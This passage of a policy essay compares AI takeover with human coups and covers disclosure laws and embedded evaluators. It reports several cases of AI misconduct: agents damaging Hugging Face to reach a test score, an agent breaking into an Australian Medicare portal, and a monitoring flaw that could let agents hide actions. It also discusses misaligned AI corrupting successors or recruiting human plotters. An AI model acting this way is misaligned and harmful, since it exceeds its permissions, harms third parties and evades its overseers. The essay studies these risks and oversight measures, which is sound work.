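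Davidson shares some of this concern. He expects future AI to get most of its training from automated tasks, which reward it for making progress and finishing on time rather than for kindness. Such an AI might use most of the future for things that people would find worthless. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 seem closer to this kind of AI than to the patient, selfless chatbots he describes, since they did a lot of damage in pursuit of a test score. The attack is a reason to trust the optimistic half of his argument less than in 2025.

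The risk of extinction is another reason to think AI takeover would be worse than human takeover. Hardly anybody wants humanity to die out, whereas an AI with goals that nobody chose might kill everyone as a side effect. A defender of Davidson's view answered, much as cousin_it answered Herd, that a dictator who could replace people might not bother to keep them alive. Another reader replied that most human desires involve other people, even if the desire is to see them cower. If people survive under a tyrant, things might also improve one day. This seems right, but AI could make a tyranny last a very long time, and some people would rather die than live under a ruler who enjoyed hurting them.

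The comparison also depends on whether alignment fails completely or narrowly. If researchers almost solve alignment, an AI that takes over is more likely to keep some human values. Someone deciding whether to support more alignment work should compare this near-miss with a narrow success, because those are the cases the extra work might change.

AI takeover still looks worse in expectation, mostly because it could kill everyone, but the evidence doesn't support a ratio as high as ten to one. In its constitution for Claude, reproduced in *Constitutional adapters* (2026), Anthropic counts a global takeover by AI or by a group of humans, including its own staff, among the most catastrophic outcomes, but it doesn't rank the two.

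### How many people should hold power

Most arguments about human takeover focus on the ruler's character. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* instead asks how the value of the future depends on how many people control it. It calls these people powerholders and assumes they differ from one another as much as randomly chosen people do.

In the main model, powerholders divide up the resources of space after superintelligence arrives. Most are "easygoers", who want a pleasant life for humanity in our own galaxy and don't care much about distant ones. A few are "bodhisattvas", a Buddhist term used here for people who hold the correct values and want to fill the universe with flourishing beings of many kinds. Others are "rivals", who want the same distant resources for something incompatible, such as copies of themselves. Bodhisattvas and rivals give up little to get these resources because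 easygoers don't want them. If there are B bodhisattvas and R rivals, the future achieves B/(B + R) of its possible value, or nothing if there are no bodhisattvas.

Suppose each powerholder has a probability p of being a bodhisattva and q of being a rival. The chance that at least one of N powerholders is either is 1 − (1 − p − q)^N, and when that happens, bodhisattvas get p/(p + q) of the resources on average. The expected value is the product of these two numbers. Forethought's example sets both p and q at one in 10,000. Forethought also considers "destroyers", who would ruin everything, perhaps by starting a physical process that destroys the universe. The table uses those values of p and q, and shows what happens if one powerholder in a million is a destroyer and a single destroyer reduces the value to zero.

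| Powerholders | Expected value without destroyers | Expected value with destroyers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1% | 1% |
| 10,000 | 43% | 43% |
| 100,000 | 50% | 45% |
| 1 million | 50% | 18% |
| 10 million | 50% | almost 0 |

Adding powerholders helps at first because each one might be a bodhisattva. Once there are enough bodhisattvas, adding more people mostly raises the chance of including a destroyer. Forethought thinks it rather unlikely that one person could destroy so much, since the others could demand safeguards before letting anyone leave the solar system.

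A second benefit comes from goods that everyone values a little. Suppose each powerholder values a unit spent on a shared good at one-thousandth of a unit spent on their own favourite project. If there are at least 1,000 powerholders and each contributes a unit, all of them do at least as well as before, because each benefits from the others' contributions. With only ten, the same deal would leave them all worse off.

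Powerholders might also improve one another's values. A lone dictator may hear only from people and AI systems that depend on him, whereas a few dozen powerholders with different beliefs can argue with one another as equals. Forethought expects most of this benefit to come from the first ten to 100 powerholders. Finding rare moral insights could require up to 10,000 powerholders, although a single one who asked AI to search thoroughly might find them without the others.

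Combining these effects, Forethought estimates that the ideal number of powerholders is between 10,000 and a million. It warns that this estimate depends heavily on guesses, and that the true ideal is probably higher because the model leaves out fairness and the tendency of power grabs to select for bad people. It concludes that preventing coups by small groups is more important than preventing less extreme concentrations of power, such as rising wealth inequality. A small group is also likely to be less diverse than the model assumes, because its members may all come from one company or administration.

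The model implies that a coup would be nearly as bad as AI takeover, because a lone ruler achieves 0.01% of the possible value while a large population achieves 50%. This follows from assuming that a future is good only if somebody uses distant galaxies in the best possible way. For someone who would be satisfied with a happy, free humanity in one galaxy, much less would be lost under a kind dictator, and a figure of 0.9 is at least conceivable. People who agree about the chances of a coup can therefore disagree about whether to accept one, because they disagree about how much better the future could be than a comfortable one.

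### The effects of each measure

A measure that limits leaders can change the risk of AI takeover directly, as well as by preventing coups. If no takeover is worth 1, human takeover 0.9 and AI takeover 0, moving one percentage point of probability from human takeover to no takeover gains 0.1 points of value, while moving one from no takeover to AI takeover loses a full point. Anyone who accepts the one-tenth argument should therefore judge coup prevention mainly by its effect on the risk of AI takeover. Finnveden agrees that people with this view need to be careful, and thinks the effects vary a lot between measures.

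In the forum discussion, Davidson went through the main measures and thought most of them would reduce both risks. The table gives the likely reasons.

| Measure | Effect on human takeover | Effect on AI takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Audits | Can reveal a loyalty that a leader planted | Can reveal goals that nobody intended |
| Security against tampering | Makes it harder for insiders to plant a loyalty | Makes it harder for an AI to pass its own goals to its successor |
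| Guardrails and monitoring | Can block or expose a leader's misuse | Can block or expose an AI's unauthorized actions |
| Clear rules for military and government AI | Give leaders less room to stretch their authority | Give AI less room to interpret orders for its own ends |
| Transparency about capabilities and computing power | Can warn others that one group is pulling far ahead | Can warn others that a project is dangerous |
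| Keeping several projects | Makes it harder for one group to dominate | May keep developers racing |

Davidson thinks security against tampering could be crucial. If AI does most of the research, a misaligned system could make its successors misaligned in the same way, perhaps with help from employees it had manipulated. It would have to get past the same signatures and checks as a chief executive trying to plant a secret loyalty. These checks also help against hackers, who might alter the training code or impersonate one of the few people with full access. One reader pointed out that limiting access to a small, trusted group doesn't stop such attacks.

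Preventing human power grabs can also deprive a misaligned AI of allies. Davidson compares such an AI to the Spanish conquistadors, who gained power in the Americas partly by helping some peoples against others. An AI could similarly offer ambitious people more power and gain influence each time one accepted. Limits on what a winner could do to the losers would also make AI development less of a race, for the reasons given in the earlier model of racing developers.

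Davidson is less certain about transparency. Someone who trusts one company to win the race and solve alignment might fear that transparency would hinder it, but he doesn't think anyone should trust a company that much.

Opposing a single, centralized project is the clearest case where reducing the risk of human takeover may increase the risk of AI takeover. Davidson guesses that one project would make human takeover more likely and AI takeover less likely. He therefore wants people who fear coups to be careful about opposing centralization, and people who fear misaligned AI to be careful about promoting it. Suppose a merger lowered the chance of AI takeover from 30% to 27% but raised the chance of human takeover from 10% to 15%. If AI takeover is worth 0 and no takeover is worth 1, the merger would be worthwhile only if human takeover were worth more than 0.4. A government that merged its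 projects could still try to limit the harm, and the coups report by Davidson and colleagues includes plans for making a centralized project coup-proof.

Spreading AI capability more widely isn't clearly safe either. As Sienicki and Sienicki argue, the effects of both concentration and diffusion depend on whether people can hold those with power accountable and challenge their decisions.

Another difficult choice is how far AI should resist the people who run it. During training, developers often produce a "helpful-only" model, which hasn't learned to refuse anything, and an insider could use it to plan a coup. One reader suggested never making such a model. Davidson found this plausible and thought developers could make one briefly when a test required it, then delete it. But another reader worried about AI that acts on its own values. If those values turned out to be terrible, people might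 be unable to correct them, and the AI might take over to enforce them.

An AI that refuses to help with a coup but lets people shut it down or retrain it avoids much of this danger. But a plotter could try to retrain it until it stopped refusing, so the safeguard depends on whether one person can order the retraining alone. Requiring several people to approve it protects against the plotter without giving the AI any power to resist.

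Alignment work can have the opposite trade-off, making AI takeover less likely while helping a would-be ruler. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current alignment techniques, and likely improvements to them, plausibly make catastrophic misuse easier. They think this is avoidable, and that the danger can be reduced by making safeguards harder to break, monitoring and restricting AI that might be misaligned, and above all good governance. Davidson doubts that solving alignment would raise the risk of a coup much, since only obvious misalignment deters plotters.

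### How prevention could backfire

One reader suggested, as a cynical possibility rather than a prediction, that a president worried about coups might try to make sure his opponents can't stage one. He could put his allies in charge of supervising AI companies, remove people he dislikes, and speed up the race with China, in the name of preventing a coup. Another reader replied that this amounts to staging a coup before someone else does, and that it is a poor strategy for almost everyone, since only one person or a small, close group can win and allies often turn on each other. The first reader agreed but noted that leaders don't always see this. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union both supported dictators whose loyalty was very doubtful.

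Warnings about AI-enabled coups can also lead a contented leader to attempt one, as Hadshar fears. The leader in the earlier example values ruling the world at 100, a secure life under mutual limits at 90 and life under a rival at 30. If an attempt to seize power has a 60% chance of success and failure would leave her under a rival, trying is worth 72 to her. If she thinks there is a 20% chance that a rival will seize power while she does nothing, waiting is worth 78, so she waits. If publicity about AI-enabled coups raises her estimate to 40%, waiting is worth only 66, so she tries to seize power first.

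Audits and divided control would make her less likely to attack, because they would reduce her chance of success as well as her rival's. If her chance fell to 30%, an attempt would be worth 51, and she would strike first only if she put the chance of a rival's coup above 65%. Warnings about coups are therefore safest when they come with safeguards that apply to everyone. It also matters who runs the safeguards. In Germany, the constitutional court decides whether to ban a party that threatens democracy, so a chancellor can't outlaw the opposition. A president who alone decided which AI companies were planning a coup would have the power over his rivals that the chancellor is denied.

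Fear of coups could also help people who worry mainly about misaligned AI. One participant in the forum discussion thought the public might understand the danger of a coup more easily than misalignment, which could make it a better argument for a pause. But a government that feared only disloyal company heads might respond by taking over their projects without slowing them down.

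## Transparency about AI used inside companies, and its security costs

Audits and monitoring protect people from takeover by humans or AI only if somebody outside the leaders' control learns the results. AI companies keep most of this information secret. They have some good reasons to, because much of it would help rivals and thieves, but secrecy would also hide an executive who was misusing the company's AI.

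### What outsiders can't see

Companies usually use their most capable models internally before anybody else can, and outsiders know little about how they use them. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, acknowledges this lack of information throughout *AI Behind Closed Doors*.

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) lists three ways a company's internal use of AI differs from public use. The company may configure the model differently, give it privileged access to company systems, and use it for work with higher stakes. When a public chatbot misbehaves, customers and journalists complain and the company often fixes it, but outsiders can't complain about a model they don't know exists. Yet most regulation requires very little until a company releases a model.

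Internal use of AI will worry people who fear human takeover, because an executive could have a version of the model that refuses nothing, and people who fear AI takeover, because the model might act without orders. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks of losing control may arise during internal use, such as when a misaligned model corrupts its successor. Tests of a finished model could not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. They also don't show whether the company's monitors cover all its internal agents, or how staff respond to an alarm.

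Davidson and colleagues propose measures such as published rules of use, reviewed access logs and briefings for legislators. These measures don't require a company to publish its training methods or weights.

### What disclosure can give away

Training methods are hard to protect once an outsider knows them. A model's weights fill a very large file, so a company can prevent visitors from copying the weights by having them work on its own machines. But a visitor who learns a better training method will still remember it after leaving. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports, without naming them, that companies and evaluators have quarrelled over information that is both valuable intellectual property and relevant to a model's risks. Such conflicts are hard to avoid because an evaluator checking whether training teaches a model to cheat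 has to know what the training rewards, and a competitor would need the same information to copy the training.

Disclosing test results can do harm even when it reveals no methods. A state that learned its rival had automated most AI research might speed up its own work, steal the model or sabotage the project. In the 2013 race model, a team that knows exactly how far behind it is may take more risk. Disclosing which site holds the best model and when its training will finish would also help a thief.

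Reports about weaknesses can also help attackers. In July and August 2026, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to test how well OpenAI monitored its internal agents. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions. Publishing the details immediately would have shown others how to do the same. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary in October. By then OpenAI had told the evaluators that it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, though they hadn't verified this. There is much less reason to keep a flaw secret once a fix works.

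Companies can also cite security to hide something embarrassing. Whoever decides what is too sensitive to publish may be someone the information would incriminate.

### Who needs to know what

A company can disclose information to some people without disclosing it to everyone. Each cell of the table lists the main benefit of disclosure, then the main danger.

| Information | Public | Regulator | Cleared auditor | Rival developers |
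|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability results | Voters see who is pulling ahead; rivals may race harder | Officials can prepare defences; a leak would reveal the company's lead | Can check that the tests were honest; little extra danger | Can confirm that a slowdown is holding; a close rival may take more risk |
| Rules of use | Anyone can object to a rule that favours one leader; little danger | Can enforce the rules; little danger | Can compare the rules with the records; little danger | Can copy good rules; little danger |
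| Large uses of computing power | Can expose a hidden project; reveals company strategy | Can question an unexplained project; a leak would reveal plans | Can trace who ordered the work; learns commercial secrets | Can verify a pause; learn each other's priorities |
| Incidents | Others can protect themselves; attackers can exploit an unfixed flaw | Can warn victims; a leak could help attackers | Can look for the cause; learns of weaknesses | Can check for the same fault; may exploit it |
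| Training methods | Researchers can look for errors; every rival gets the recipe | Can judge a disputed safety claim; a leak gives away the recipe | Can look for a planted loyalty; may take the secrets to a rival | Can share safety techniques; the developer may lose its lead |
| Weights | Anyone can study the model; anyone can misuse it | Can run its own tests; creates another copy to steal | Can examine the model's internals; a copy could leave the building | Can test each other's models; gives the model away |

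Rivals and spies can learn anything that is made public. The last column therefore covers private exchanges, such as those between two companies that have agreed to slow down and want to check on each other.

Rules for how a model may be used are the easiest to publish. A thief would learn nothing useful from a rule that the model must not help anyone, including its developer, seize power. An employee could also cite the rule if an executive ordered an exception.

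Capability results require more care, but the public doesn't need most of the detail. If a company disclosed that an unreleased model could do most of a junior researcher's work, legislators would have warning that the company was changing. The company could give the exact scores only to a regulator, since a competitor could learn much more from them about how far behind it was.

Records of computing use can be similarly coarse. Suppose a company with a million chips reports that 60% of them serve customers, 30% train new models and 10% do "other research". A regulator could reasonably ask who ordered the work on those last 100,000 chips and why. The percentages would reveal something about the company's strategy but none of its training methods. They would be much better for detecting a large secret project than a loyalty secretly trained into a model, because retraining an existing model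 might use only a tiny share of the chips.

Auditors looking for planted loyalties need the training data and the model's internals, since access to these determined whether auditors succeeded in the experiments on hidden objectives. But they can examine both on the company's premises. The public needs to know whether the auditors had full access and what they concluded, but it doesn't need to know how the company trained the model.

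A regulator may ignore confidential reports or side with the people they concern, so several bodies should receive them, including legislators from more than one party. The public should at least know when a report arrived and what kinds of information the company withheld, so that somebody can ask questions.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, but most of its duties apply only to those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), these large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including risk from internal use and from models that get around oversight. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, they must also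 send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

The office must restrict access to these summaries, and the state's public records law doesn't cover them. A developer has to publish a report on a model only when it makes that model available to outsiders other than evaluators. A developer could therefore use a model internally for a year without publishing a report on it.

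Quarterly summaries may also come too late. If summaries go out every 91 days and an executive misuses a new model for 56 days, starting on a random day, there is a 38% chance (35 ÷ 91) that the misuse will end before the next summary is due. The summary also covers only risk assessments the company has made, and the company may not have assessed this risk.

SB 53 addresses accidents more than misuse of AI by leaders. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers the same kinds of AI behaviour as the Illinois law's, so it too might miss an executive who directed an obedient AI to help him take power. The harm must also amount to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The definition excludes lawful activity by the federal government, and the law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract. State officials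 might therefore learn little about a president and a company working together.

Its new whistleblower protections are also narrow, covering only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer in another department who noticed something strange would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that New York and California require the same frameworks and transparency reports and define catastrophic risk in the same way. New York's law therefore has the same gap concerning leaders as California's.

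The amended text on the New York State Senate's website is stricter in other ways. A new office in the Department of Financial Services must agree to any alternative schedule for internal-use summaries, and it can consider further reporting requirements. Privately held large developers must name everyone who owns at least 5% of the company, which would help officials see who might control its AI. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Both states require a report within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

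The penalties are small for the largest companies. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation, and New York can fine one up to $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one. A $3 million fine is 0.015% of revenue for a company with $20 billion in revenue.

Both states let developers redact the documents they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Developers must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. Keeping the text could help a later investigation, but these rules don't require anyone independent to check the redactions when the documents are published.

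The European Commission published its code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but companies that follow the code can use it to show that they comply with the EU's binding AI Act. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) contrasts California's public reports with the AI Act, under which companies send similar disclosures directly to regulators. But the Act's duties for these models depend largely on a company putting a model on the European market, so it is unclear how far they apply to a model used only inside the company. *AI Behind Closed Doors* suggests that some existing frameworks could in theory cover internal deployment, but notes that other experts see a potential loophole.

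### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website during an internal test. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the case from documents the government released in November. The agent was researching medical spending and lacked the usual safeguards of public models. After failing to get non-public data from one health agency, it hacked into a portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It read some of the portal's program files and settings and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

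The break-in happened on 18 June US time, which was 19 June in Australia. OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August, after a review covering billions of agent runs. On 10 September the company emailed a mailbox that Services Australia, the agency in charge of the portal, keeps for security tips from the public. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* gives the usual figure for the delay, which counts from the US date of the break-in to the Australian date of the email. The delay was 83 days on Australian time. OpenAI knew about the breach for at least the last 29 of those days and may not have known before then.

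OpenAI said it had spent the time between discovery and notification "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later told a parliamentary inquiry that it should have warned those affected much sooner, even with partial information. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed the breach might never have become known without the company's email.

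The government was slow too. Services Australia took almost 36 hours to notice the email. It confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office learned of the breach on 19 September.

The next table shows when OpenAI would have had to report the breach if each rule had applied, assuming it discovered the breach on 12 August.

| Rule | Deadline | Recipient | Whether it applied |
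|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53: 15 days after discovery | 27 August | California's Office of Emergency Services | Probably not |
| RAISE Act: 72 hours after discovery | 15 August | New York's Department of Financial Services | No, it starts in 2027 |
| Hypothetical duty to tell the victim within 72 hours | 15 August | Services Australia | Hypothetical |
| The same duty, if monitors had caught the breach at once | 22 June | Services Australia | Hypothetical |

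The breach probably doesn't meet SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident. All but one of the types of incident it lists require death, injury or catastrophic harm. The other type is a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, and the published account doesn't show that the agent did this. New York uses the same definition, so an identical breach in 2027 would probably fall outside its law too.

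Neither law would have guaranteed that Australia heard about the incident. California's office may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but the law doesn't mention foreign governments. A report to European regulators under the AI Act would have reached Australia only if somebody forwarded it. A duty to tell the victim would have helped much more, by giving Services Australia a warning 26 days earlier.

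Better monitoring could have saved more time than any reporting deadline, since a company can't report what it hasn't noticed. Searching old records is also expensive. OpenAI's review of about 50 petabytes of data was costing more than US$500,000 a day. The company told the inquiry that it had warned more than 100 organizations worldwide about incidents involving its agents.

Telling the public on 12 August would have been a mistake, because the portal was still online and hackers could have looked for the same flaw. A private warning to Services Australia would have avoided this danger. Once the portal was offline, there was much less reason for secrecy. Yet on 18 September an official at the agency wrote that he would ask OpenAI to publish nothing about the breach without mutual agreement. A government that receives a confidential report may also want to control when the public finds out,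 sometimes for political reasons.

Two days earlier, OpenAI had published a framework for reporting misalignment, along with six incidents that apparently didn't include this one. Tom's Hardware reports that cases affecting other organizations go on a "Slow Track", with an initial notice as soon as possible. That leaves time to fix a flaw, but the company decides how long to take. Australia is considering mandatory reporting of cyber incidents involving AI, which OpenAI says it would welcome.

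The people who found this breach weren't investigating their own boss. If an executive had ordered it, the staff deciding whether to report it might have answered to him. A legal deadline gives them a reason to report it, but someone the executive doesn't control also needs to see the records.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside an AI company with something like an employee's access. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in an assessment of their internal use of AI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), they gave more direct access to private information and more editorial independence than in earlier outside evaluations. In September, Anthropic promised evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

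Anthropic's arrangement with METR is the more generous so far. CNA reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the model. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks and incidents, but it can require narrow redactions. METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing the hidden text.

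Anthropic plans three levels of access for evaluators. Those at the lowest level do narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. Those at the middle level get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. METR has the highest level. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, started at the lowest level, so Anthropic could prevent it from publishing an unwelcome result.

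By early November, METR had published reviews of two parts of Anthropic's August risk report, one on misalignment in high-stakes settings and one on automated research. These are real results within two months of the pledge, though neither part was about leaders misusing AI.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations in November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports what each will examine:

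- **Apollo Research** will look at whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether the company's safeguards would notice.
- **METR** will assess alignment and monitoring during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning.
- **Transluce** will review the company's own alignment tests.
- **Goodfire** will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish its findings.

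ITPro also quotes OpenAI as offering material such as unreleased versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each evaluation needs. Apollo Research's team of six will stay for four months, while Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. Such rules can help protect training methods, because assessors can still remember what they learned after their access ends.

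Critics say this falls short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, complains that the assessors have narrow assignments, that only two of the four organizations seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replies in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme and thinks OpenAI chose good partners, but agrees that the programme doesn't give the access Altman pledged.

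The limits on conversations matter most for detecting abuse by leaders. If an employee without prior approval contacts Apollo Research's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion. Assessors can ask to speak to more people, but an engineer who suspected an executive of abuse would probably want to talk without the company knowing. METR proposed in October that developers allow private interviews with staff, which would largely solve this problem.

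Apollo Research did secure the right to explain its working conditions publicly, which its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "meta-transparency". This helps readers judge how far to trust a reassuring conclusion, because finding no problem means little if the evaluators couldn't look in the right places. Apollo's terms improve on those of METR and Redwood Research, which had no independent right to disclose redactions after their earlier summer test of OpenAI's monitors.

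The companies also choose their evaluators, who may soften criticism to keep their access. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers make specific safety claims and evaluators publicly report whether the evidence supports them. That would make it harder for a company to steer evaluators towards harmless questions, provided its claims included the important ones. A regulator could help by choosing the evaluators, or by setting the claims and giving evaluators a legal right of access.

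Embedded evaluators add to the risk of leaks, but the increase may be small. Suppose 1,000 employees know a company's training secrets, and each has a one-in-10,000 chance of leaking them in a given year. The chance of at least one leak is about 9.5%. Adding 20 equally trustworthy evaluators raises it to 9.7%. If each evaluator were ten times as likely to leak as an employee, it would be 11.3%. But for a secret that only 20 employees know, adding 20 equally trustworthy evaluators would double the risk, from about 0.2% to 0.4%. Companies therefore have a good reason to let only one or two evaluators see their most closely held secrets, but not to keep every evaluator out, since a secret known to only a few people could be a plot.

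None of the assignments announced by December specifically involved checking how executives use the most capable models. Apollo Research might find signs of a planted loyalty while looking for models that undermine their developers, but a model that faithfully obeyed the company's chief executive could easily pass such a test. Evaluators looking for misuse by leaders would need tamper-proof records of who instructed the model, including the most senior staff. They could study those records on site and publish whether they found unexplained gaps, without revealing how the company trains its models.
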